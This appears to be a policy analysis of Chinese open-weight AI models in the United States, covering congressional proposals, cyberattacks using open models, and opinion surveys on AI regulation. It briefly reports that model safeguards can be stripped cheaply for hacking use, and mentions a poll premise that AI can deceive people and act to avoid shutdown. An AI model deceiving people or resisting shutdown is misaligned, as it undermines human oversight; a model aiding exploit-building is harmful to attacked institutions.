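*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that all three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. Other companies openly chose Chinese models in August. Fortune (2026) reported that Thomson Reuters had built a model on Qwen to do document reviews that Claude used to do, and that Harvey, a legal software company backed by OpenAI, had built one on K3.

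Figures for the whole economy are much rougher. In July, Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens that American companies processed through OpenRouter, up from an estimated share of less than 10% a year earlier (eWeek, *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter*, 2026). The House committees reported that 60% of American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, which would put the Chinese share somewhat lower.

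The committees warned that OpenRouter's data could greatly understate use of Chinese models, because it does not include models that companies run on their own machines. The data could also overstate use, because OpenRouter's customers like to shop around. Chinese models' share of spending could also be much smaller than their share of tokens. If they had 60% of the tokens and cost a tenth as much per token as other models, they would receive about 13% of the spending (0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 10)).

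### Bans limited to government and critical infrastructure

The committees' chairmen, the Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared Chinese AI to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen wrote that the response to the warning had come far too late.

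They argued that models could be a worse problem than radio equipment, because a company can find a radio on a mast, but a downloaded model can end up in many products under another name and take months to replace. They wanted Congress to act before dependence on the models made action too expensive.

The comparison with Huawei is limited because network equipment needs continuing support from its manufacturer, while a model on a company's own servers can run without Moonshot's support and sends it no data. Companies that fear losing access can also keep copies of the model, whereas Huawei's customers could not copy its equipment.

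Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen wanted to keep Chinese models out of government systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and to stop federal cybersecurity grants from paying for them. The chairmen did not propose a general ban. The Department of Homeland Security had already excluded DeepSeek from civilian agencies, in an order that became public in October. According to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), the chairmen's 12 recommendations also included an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.

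A limited ban makes sense given who bears the risk. A hidden flaw in a travel company's chatbot hurts the company and its customers, but one in a power grid's software may cut off electricity to millions of people who never chose the model. The committees also argued that ordinary tests may not detect every way Chinese models behave differently. A government can reasonably refuse a supplier it distrusts without proving that the product is faulty.

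Uren found this part of the report "a bit handwavy", since any AI model might have flaws that tests miss. He also thought DoorDash's precautions were the right response whatever country a model came from. He thought the larger danger was commercial, because American open models were not as good as the Chinese ones. In response, the committees proposed a national programme to give American open developers public computing power, government customers and lawful access to leading closed models for training. These developers would gain most from the programme, and companies that sell closed models to agencies would gain from the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably dislike the training provision, which would let competitors distil their models legally.

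The table shows how each approach would apply to three cases.

| Approach | A travel company runs K3 for customer service | A contractor uses K3 in work for a federal agency | A developer wants to publish a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free publication | Allowed | Allowed, unless the agency objects | Allowed |
| Limited ban | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Mandatory safety tests | Allowed if K3 passes | Allowed if K3 passes | Allowed only if it is safe without its safeguards |
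| Tiered release | Allowed | Allowed, unless the agency objects | Selected defenders first, weights later or never |

### Whether use changed the proposals

In July officials discussed blocking American cloud companies from dealing with Chinese developers. By November the administration was considering a much milder measure. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story of 18 November 2026, described a plan to make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. It cited three unnamed people who said officials wanted to discourage use of the models without angering industry or Beijing.

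The wide use of Chinese models probably explains part of this retreat. The companies that objected in July hosted the models, built on them or sold chips to run them. Even the two chairmen, who wanted Americans to stop depending on China, concluded that the United States had no open model at a comparable price. In the 1990s, too, officials loosened controls on encryption software after businesses came to need it.

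But use by American companies can be only part of the explanation. Officials had also drafted and dropped restrictions in 2025, when Chinese models accounted for less than a tenth of American companies' traffic on OpenRouter. Three other reasons would have favoured milder measures even if no American company had used K3. The administration disliked regulating AI in general, a ban would have faced a constitutional challenge, and some officials did not want a new quarrel with Beijing.

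The use of Chinese models also increased demand for controls on them. The House investigation began because companies were adopting these models, and K3's quality led officials to revive plans they had abandoned. The models' spread seems to have made officials more eager to act but less willing to take drastic measures.

Informal pressure may matter more than either. Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese models, although no law required it to. SpaceX, which bought the company in August and develops its own Grok models, had a commercial reason to want the phase-out. A disclosure rule would put similar pressure on other companies, but a label saying "Chinese AI" would not tell customers whether their data went to China. Airbnb said its customers' data did not go there.

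### The autumn attacks

Open models gained the hacking ability that AISI had been watching for in about the time its figures implied, which was four to seven months after Mythos Preview, or between early August and early November. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, about as well as Mythos Preview. The House committees added that someone could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The developer competes with Zhipu, but CAISI's parent agency also rated the model the best open-weight model yet at hacking.

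Over a few days in late September and early October, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cited public reports that the attacker had used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model. According to CyberScoop, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, and that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models.

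These attacks are the best evidence against free publication, because the danger had only been predicted before. They are weaker evidence of how much open weights contributed to the danger, because some attackers used resold access to models they could not download, and could have done so even if nobody had published any weights. The centre also judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

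The November proposals would not have done much about the attacks either, because a rule on what Airbnb discloses or what a federal contractor installs does not affect a hacker abroad. Amodei had made the same point about bans in July. Tests or delays before publication would address the attacks more directly, but only if Chinese developers took part.

### China's position

Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI in his July speech at the World AI Conference, but around the same time the Chinese Ministry of Commerce was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. In Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, Andrew Polk and Kendra Schaefer describe the government as trying to keep Chinese models competitive, limit security risks and stay in control.

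The two policies are compatible, because China gains influence when foreigners build on its models but may still not want to give away the strongest ones. The House committees quoted a State Council instruction to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". They also quoted researchers at a state academy who recommended cheap exports that would bind users to Chinese technology. These quotations are evidence of what some officials want, but developers also publish weights for commercial reasons, such as winning customers who would not trust a Chinese API.

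A proposal for new Chinese export controls followed in October. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thought Beijing was making clear that it could stop exports but was not doing so. Neither China nor the United States could recall weights that were already published. If China stopped Moonshot from publishing its next model, users abroad would still have K3 but would gradually fall behind.

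Model developers can also tighten their terms without a government order. TechInformed reports that K3's licence requires some businesses that sell access to the model to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, and requires products above certain user or revenue thresholds to carry its branding. Companies that use K3 only internally are exempt.

### Countries that fear depending on one supplier

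The June order gave governments outside the United States and China a reason to favor open weights. At that month's G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron warned the United States about the consequences if it "from one day to the next can turn off the switch". National Law Review quotes him as saying this would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

Open weights answer that fear better than a promise could. AISI stresses their dangers but also describes them as a dependable base that providers cannot change or withdraw. An article in Just Security points out that most governments and universities will never be able to train a leading model, so many will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. It argues that if the United States shut down its own open developers, they would build on Chinese models instead.

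Having the weights does not make a country fully independent, however. Lawfare published a counter-argument that free Chinese weights can create dependence on the products sold around them. A ministry that runs a Chinese model may come to rely on Chinese cloud services, support and updates. It also needs someone to train the next version, and it needs chips, the best of which come from American companies that need their government's permission to export them.

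## Do people who use AI more want fewer controls?

Americans who taped music at home were more tolerant of copying than those who did not, and TikTok users opposed a ban much more than non-users did. If AI follows the same pattern, support for controls should weaken as more people use it. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 allow only a partial, indirect test, because most covered regulation in general rather than who may download a model.

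### The Annenberg panel

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the most careful comparison of AI users and non-users. The center, part of the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 American adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July. Respondents came from a randomly recruited panel, and 1,241 took part both times. The survey asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI.

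The center counted people as heavy users if they had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, and as light users if they had used it from one to a few times. The table gives percentages of each group.

| Group | People surveyed, June–July | Too little, Feb–March | Too little, June–July | About right, June–July | Too much, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 1,320 | 65 | 68 | 22 | 8 |
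| Non-users | 253 | 67 | 71 | 15 | 13 |
| Light users | 583 | 70 | 70 | 21 | 8 |
| Heavy users | 483 | 60 | 63 | 29 | 6 |

The overall rise from 65% to 68% could be chance, and so could the 8-point gap between non-users and heavy users in June and July, because those groups are small. For a simple random sample, the variance of a share *p* among *n* people is *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*. The center's survey gives some respondents more weight than others to match the population, which multiplies the variance by 1.67, the survey's design effect.

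1. For non-users, the variance is 1.67 × 0.71 × 0.29 / 253, or 0.00136.
2. For heavy users, it is 1.67 × 0.63 × 0.37 / 483, or 0.00081.
3. The variance of the gap is the sum, 0.00217. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.047, or 4.7 points.
4. The 95% interval is 8 ± 1.96 × 4.7, or from about −1 to 17 points.

The interval includes zero, so non-users and heavy users may hold the same view. It also includes 17, so the true gap may be twice the gap in the survey. The calculation assumes that the design effect for the whole sample also applies to each group, which is only roughly true.

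In the spring the gap was 7 points, with an interval from about −3 to 17. This is weak confirmation, since most of the same people answered both times. Heavy users stand out slightly more when compared with everyone else combined, with an interval from just above zero to 14 points in the summer and from 2 to 16 in the spring. However, regrouping people after seeing the results makes it easier to find a difference. Heavy users are probably somewhat less eager for new regulation, but the difference may be very small.

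Being satisfied with current regulation is also different from wanting less of it. Heavy users were about twice as likely as non-users to say the government had done about the right amount, but only half as likely to say it had done too much. Some non-users may distrust the government as well as AI.

Party affiliation made more difference than AI use. Among Democrats, 80% said the government had done too little, compared with 58% of Republicans. Party doesn't explain the gap between users and non-users, though, because about a third of each party used AI heavily.

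Even a large increase in use would change the overall result only slightly. If every American became a heavy user and adopted the views of the heavy users in this survey, 63% would still say the government had done too little.

### Why the gap does not show that use changes minds

As with home taping, people who already approved of AI may have been more likely to take it up. Age or occupation could also affect both how much people use AI and what they think of regulation.

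Growth in use can make users as a group look more cautious even when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose 40 people in a town of 100 use AI, and 60% of users and 70% of non-users want more regulation. If 20 typical non-users then start using AI at work, the share of users who want more regulation rises from 60% to 63%, because the new users keep their old opinions. Something like this may be happening, since many Americans now use AI because their employer requires it.

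The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a related gap in expectations about AI. In the survey, 54% of non-users expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the center adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. How much people had heard about AI made no difference once the center adjusted for use.

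Using AI may make people more hopeful about it, and hopeful people may want less regulation. But people who are already hopeful may also be more likely to use AI, and adjusting for age or income cannot rule that out.

Interviewing the same people twice could help separate these explanations if many of them had started using AI between the interviews. But reported use fell slightly in this panel, with the share of heavy users falling from 38% to 34% and the share of non-users rising from 16% to 21%.

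Over those four months, opinion did change on data centers, which AI requires. Opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61%, with increases of 11 or 12 points in all three groups. In the summer, 60% of heavy users were opposed, almost as many as the 64% of non-users.

### Use, confidence and tested knowledge

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, by Katherine Ognyanova and other researchers, reports that the share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026. Confidence that AI would act in the public interest barely changed, at 46%. The 2026 survey covered 5,154 adults, but the researchers did not choose them at random.

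In that survey, 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Daily users were almost as likely to be worried about AI (48%) as Americans overall (50%). Among employed adults, 31% said their job required them to use AI.

Overall confidence held steady, but Democrats' confidence fell from 56% to 44% while Republicans' rose from 45% to 56%. Even so, majorities in both parties wanted strict regulation. The parties' change of position had a clearer effect on opinion than the 22-point rise in use.

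The same researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users got 49% of the answers right on average, and adults overall got 48%. If people could answer only "accurate" or "inaccurate", someone guessing at random would get 50% right on average.

Knowing about AI may affect opinion differently from using it. In the autumn of 2025, a polling firm working for the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 adults what AI could already do. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the 24% who answered at least 12 of 16 questions correctly used AI about as much as everyone else but wanted stronger regulation. Of this group, 79% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48%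 of those with the lowest scores.

The test was not a neutral measure of knowledge. Bryson Gillette marked people correct for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. Someone who believes this has more reason to worry, whether or not they know much else about AI. The result also suited the sponsor, a campaign group.

Daily users in that survey were more open to unrestricted development, which 39% supported, but the two approaches they supported most were regulating AI like software and regulating it like medicines. Respondents judged each approach separately, and some evidently supported opposite policies. Among those who work on AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was their most popular choice.

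The AI Policy Institute's *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports that voters who thought AI was powerful wanted more restrictions. As models improve, more people may find them useful and more may find them frightening, so use and support for controls can rise together.

The best evidence that heavy use weakens support for control comes from the Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). In May 2026, Morning Consult asked 1,501 adults whether they would trust their member of Congress or the head of an AI company more on AI regulation. Of all adults, 34% chose their member of Congress, 26% chose the company head and 40% were not sure. Among the 18% who used AI several times a day, 44% chose the company head and 34% chose their member of Congress.

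These heavy users chose Congress exactly as often as the public did. They were less often unsure and correspondingly more likely to choose company heads. Trusting a company head's judgment also doesn't mean wanting fewer rules, since several of these executives have called for regulation.

The same poll also conflicts with Annenberg's on support for a local data center, which was two-thirds among Morning Consult's heavy users but only 17% among Annenberg's a few weeks later. Morning Consult defined heavy use more narrowly, and its group had only about 270 people, but neither could easily explain a difference of about 50 points. People who report very heavy use in an online poll may be unusual in other ways. Washington AI Network released the results on the day of its annual gala, whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia.

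### Concern has grown along with use

Surveys that repeated their questions generally found that use and concern both increased.

| Source | Use | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, US adults | Use chatbots: 33% in 2024, 49% in February 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI: 37% in 2021, 52% in June 2026 |
| Fox News, registered voters | Use AI at least monthly: 42% in June 2025, 48% in December 2025 | Extremely or very worried: 56% in late 2023, 63% in December 2025 |
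| Rutgers, US adults | Have used a major AI tool: 50% in late 2024, 72% in summer 2026 | Angry about AI: 19% in late 2024, 30% in summer 2026 |

The Pew figures are from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) and a later Pew survey (2026). Pew slightly reworded its chatbot question between 2024 and 2026, but that is too small a change to explain a 16-point rise. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025 alone.

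According to Gallup (2026), however, Americans' attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026, especially among young adults. Use grew throughout, so it cannot be the only influence on opinion. News about jobs, data centers and accidents may matter more.

Young people use AI most and are increasingly worried about it, but they are less likely than older people to call regulating it urgent. Fox News found in December 2025 that voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use AI monthly. Worry had risen by 13 points in two years among voters under 30, compared with 7 points overall. When Fox News (2026) asked in May whether regulating AI was urgent, 69% of voters under 30 said it was, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over.

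Most voters of every age wanted some control. In the May poll, 77% called regulation urgent, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. In an Associated Press-NORC poll taken as the 2026 midterm elections approached, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about half said the same about promoting innovation.

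People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want to do without it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that in September very few Americans wanted to stop AI development. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, and more people wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it. These views are compatible both with opening American models to Americans and with keeping them from everyone else.

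### What voters said about access in June 2026

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and just before the government forced it offline. Three questions in its *AI Toplines* (2026) bear on access.

| Question | Support control | Take the other side | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government limit the sharing of AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversary nations? | 64% | 16% | 19% |
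| Should companies have to protect advanced AI systems so that foreign governments cannot obtain proprietary technology? | 70% | 14% | 17% |
| Which matters more, keeping powerful AI from America's enemies or giving developers the freedom to innovate? | 71% | 17% | 12% |

72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats supported the limits on sharing. AIPI had found almost the same result twice before, although its earlier questions were about making exports of powerful models illegal and did not mention hardware. Support was 63%, with 14% against, in the poll Time reported in June 2024, and 63%, with 15% against, in January 2025, as R1 came out. The share of Americans using chatbots rose by about half over roughly the same two years. These polls are the nearest thing to a time series on access, and they show no weakening of support for controls.

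The wording probably helped keep support high, because few voters would choose to share powerful technology with "America's enemies". The first two questions, like the earlier polls on exports and on the security of weights, did not mention models that companies choose to publish.

Another question in the poll has a clearer implication for open weights, though it did not mention them. About 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Nobody can switch off downloaded copies of a model, so a literal off-switch requirement would prevent developers from publishing the weights of those systems. The question did not offer a compromise like the one in California's SB 1047, whose shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

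The AI Policy Institute's poll found that most voters supported limits on access, but it can't show whether AI users and non-users differed because the institute did not ask respondents how much they used AI. *AI Crosstabs* (2026) breaks down the results by gender, party, race, education, 2024 vote and age.

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June, six days after the government's order against Anthropic. Of those surveyed, 80% would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk. When the government and AI companies disagree about safety, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say, 16% preferred the companies and 35% were not sure.

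Respondents were much less sure about the particular dispute. When asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they did not know enough about the situation. On general policy, Verasight reports that 89% supported independent safety reviews and 11% opposed them, which leaves nobody undecided. Many of those 89% probably had no firm view.

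### Developers who use open models

Software developers have more direct experience of open models than the general public. In May 2026, the research firm SlashData worked with Mozilla to survey developers worldwide. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* (2026) reports that 79% of developers adding AI to their applications used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

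Mozilla describes the survey as covering "950+ developers", while SlashData gives 1,494. Both appear to be right. SlashData calculated the 79% from all 1,494 developers and used 954 professional developers from the same survey to compare companies of different sizes. Mozilla seems to have quoted the smaller number with results from the full group.

Developers also don't always rely on the models they use. Among those who used open models, 51% ran them in finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. Multiplying these rates by the share of developers who used each type suggests that about 40% of all the developers had an open model in a finished product and about 45% had a closed one. Developers who used open models complained mainly about running and maintaining them, and seldom about their performance.

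The survey shows how many developers would have something to lose from limits on open weights, but not how many would oppose those limits. A developer who uses both open and closed models could accept a delay before the strongest weights are published, as many of the organisations that wrote to NTIA did in 2024. Businesses effectively defended home taping and encryption, and the 79% of developers who use open models are a large group who might defend open weights. But about 63% of them (50 / 79) also use a closed model, which they could fall back on.

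Use was highest in Greater China and East Asia, both at 89%. Some of that may reflect access rather than preference, because Anthropic, for example, does not sell Claude commercially in China.

### A survey that would settle the question

In September 2023, voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models by 47% to 23%, according to AIPI. Time wrote that AIPI's June 2024 poll suggested voters were skeptical of open-source AI, but gave no percentage. In July 2024, AIPI asked nearly 1,000 people about the views of Donald Trump and his allies on AI. Digital Future Daily's *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) said the results might "give pause to open-source acolytes".

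All three polls took place before DeepSeek published R1, so they cannot show how opinion changed once anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best closed ones. No later series of polls appears to have tracked opinion on open weights as Pew's four surveys did for a TikTok ban.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. In July 2026 CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, asked visitors to its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms about American restrictions on Chinese AI. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), a German-language report on the results, states that 4,717 people answered within 24 hours and that 89.6% thought AI models could develop quickly only through open use. The respondents chose to take part, and people who visit a Chinese broadcaster's site are unlikely to be typical of their countries, so the poll provides almost no evidence about public opinion abroad.

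A better survey would ask separately about using a model, downloading it, modifying it and training a copy on its answers. It would explain what weights are in two neutral sentences, check that respondents had understood, and let them say they had no opinion. Researchers would ask the same people the same questions every year and record how often each person used AI and for what.

It would also need two experiments, because the spread of a model and a person's own use of it may have different effects:

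- To test the effect of spread, researchers could tell a random half of respondents that a comparable model is already free to download, and tell the other half nothing about availability. If the people who knew about the substitute were less willing to restrict a new release, they would be applying the marginal-risk argument themselves.
- To test the effect of use, researchers could give a random half of non-users a free subscription to a leading chatbot for six months. Any later difference between the two halves would be due to the subscription, since chance alone decided who got it.

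The second experiment would need about 2,300 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point effect on a view that 68% of people hold, assuming Annenberg's design effect of 1.67 (1.67 × 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.68 × 0.32 / 0.05²). Annenberg's summer survey had 253 non-users. Some people would also ignore the free subscription. If only half the recipients used it, a 5-point effect on those who did would appear as a 2.5-point difference, and the experiment would need four times as many people.
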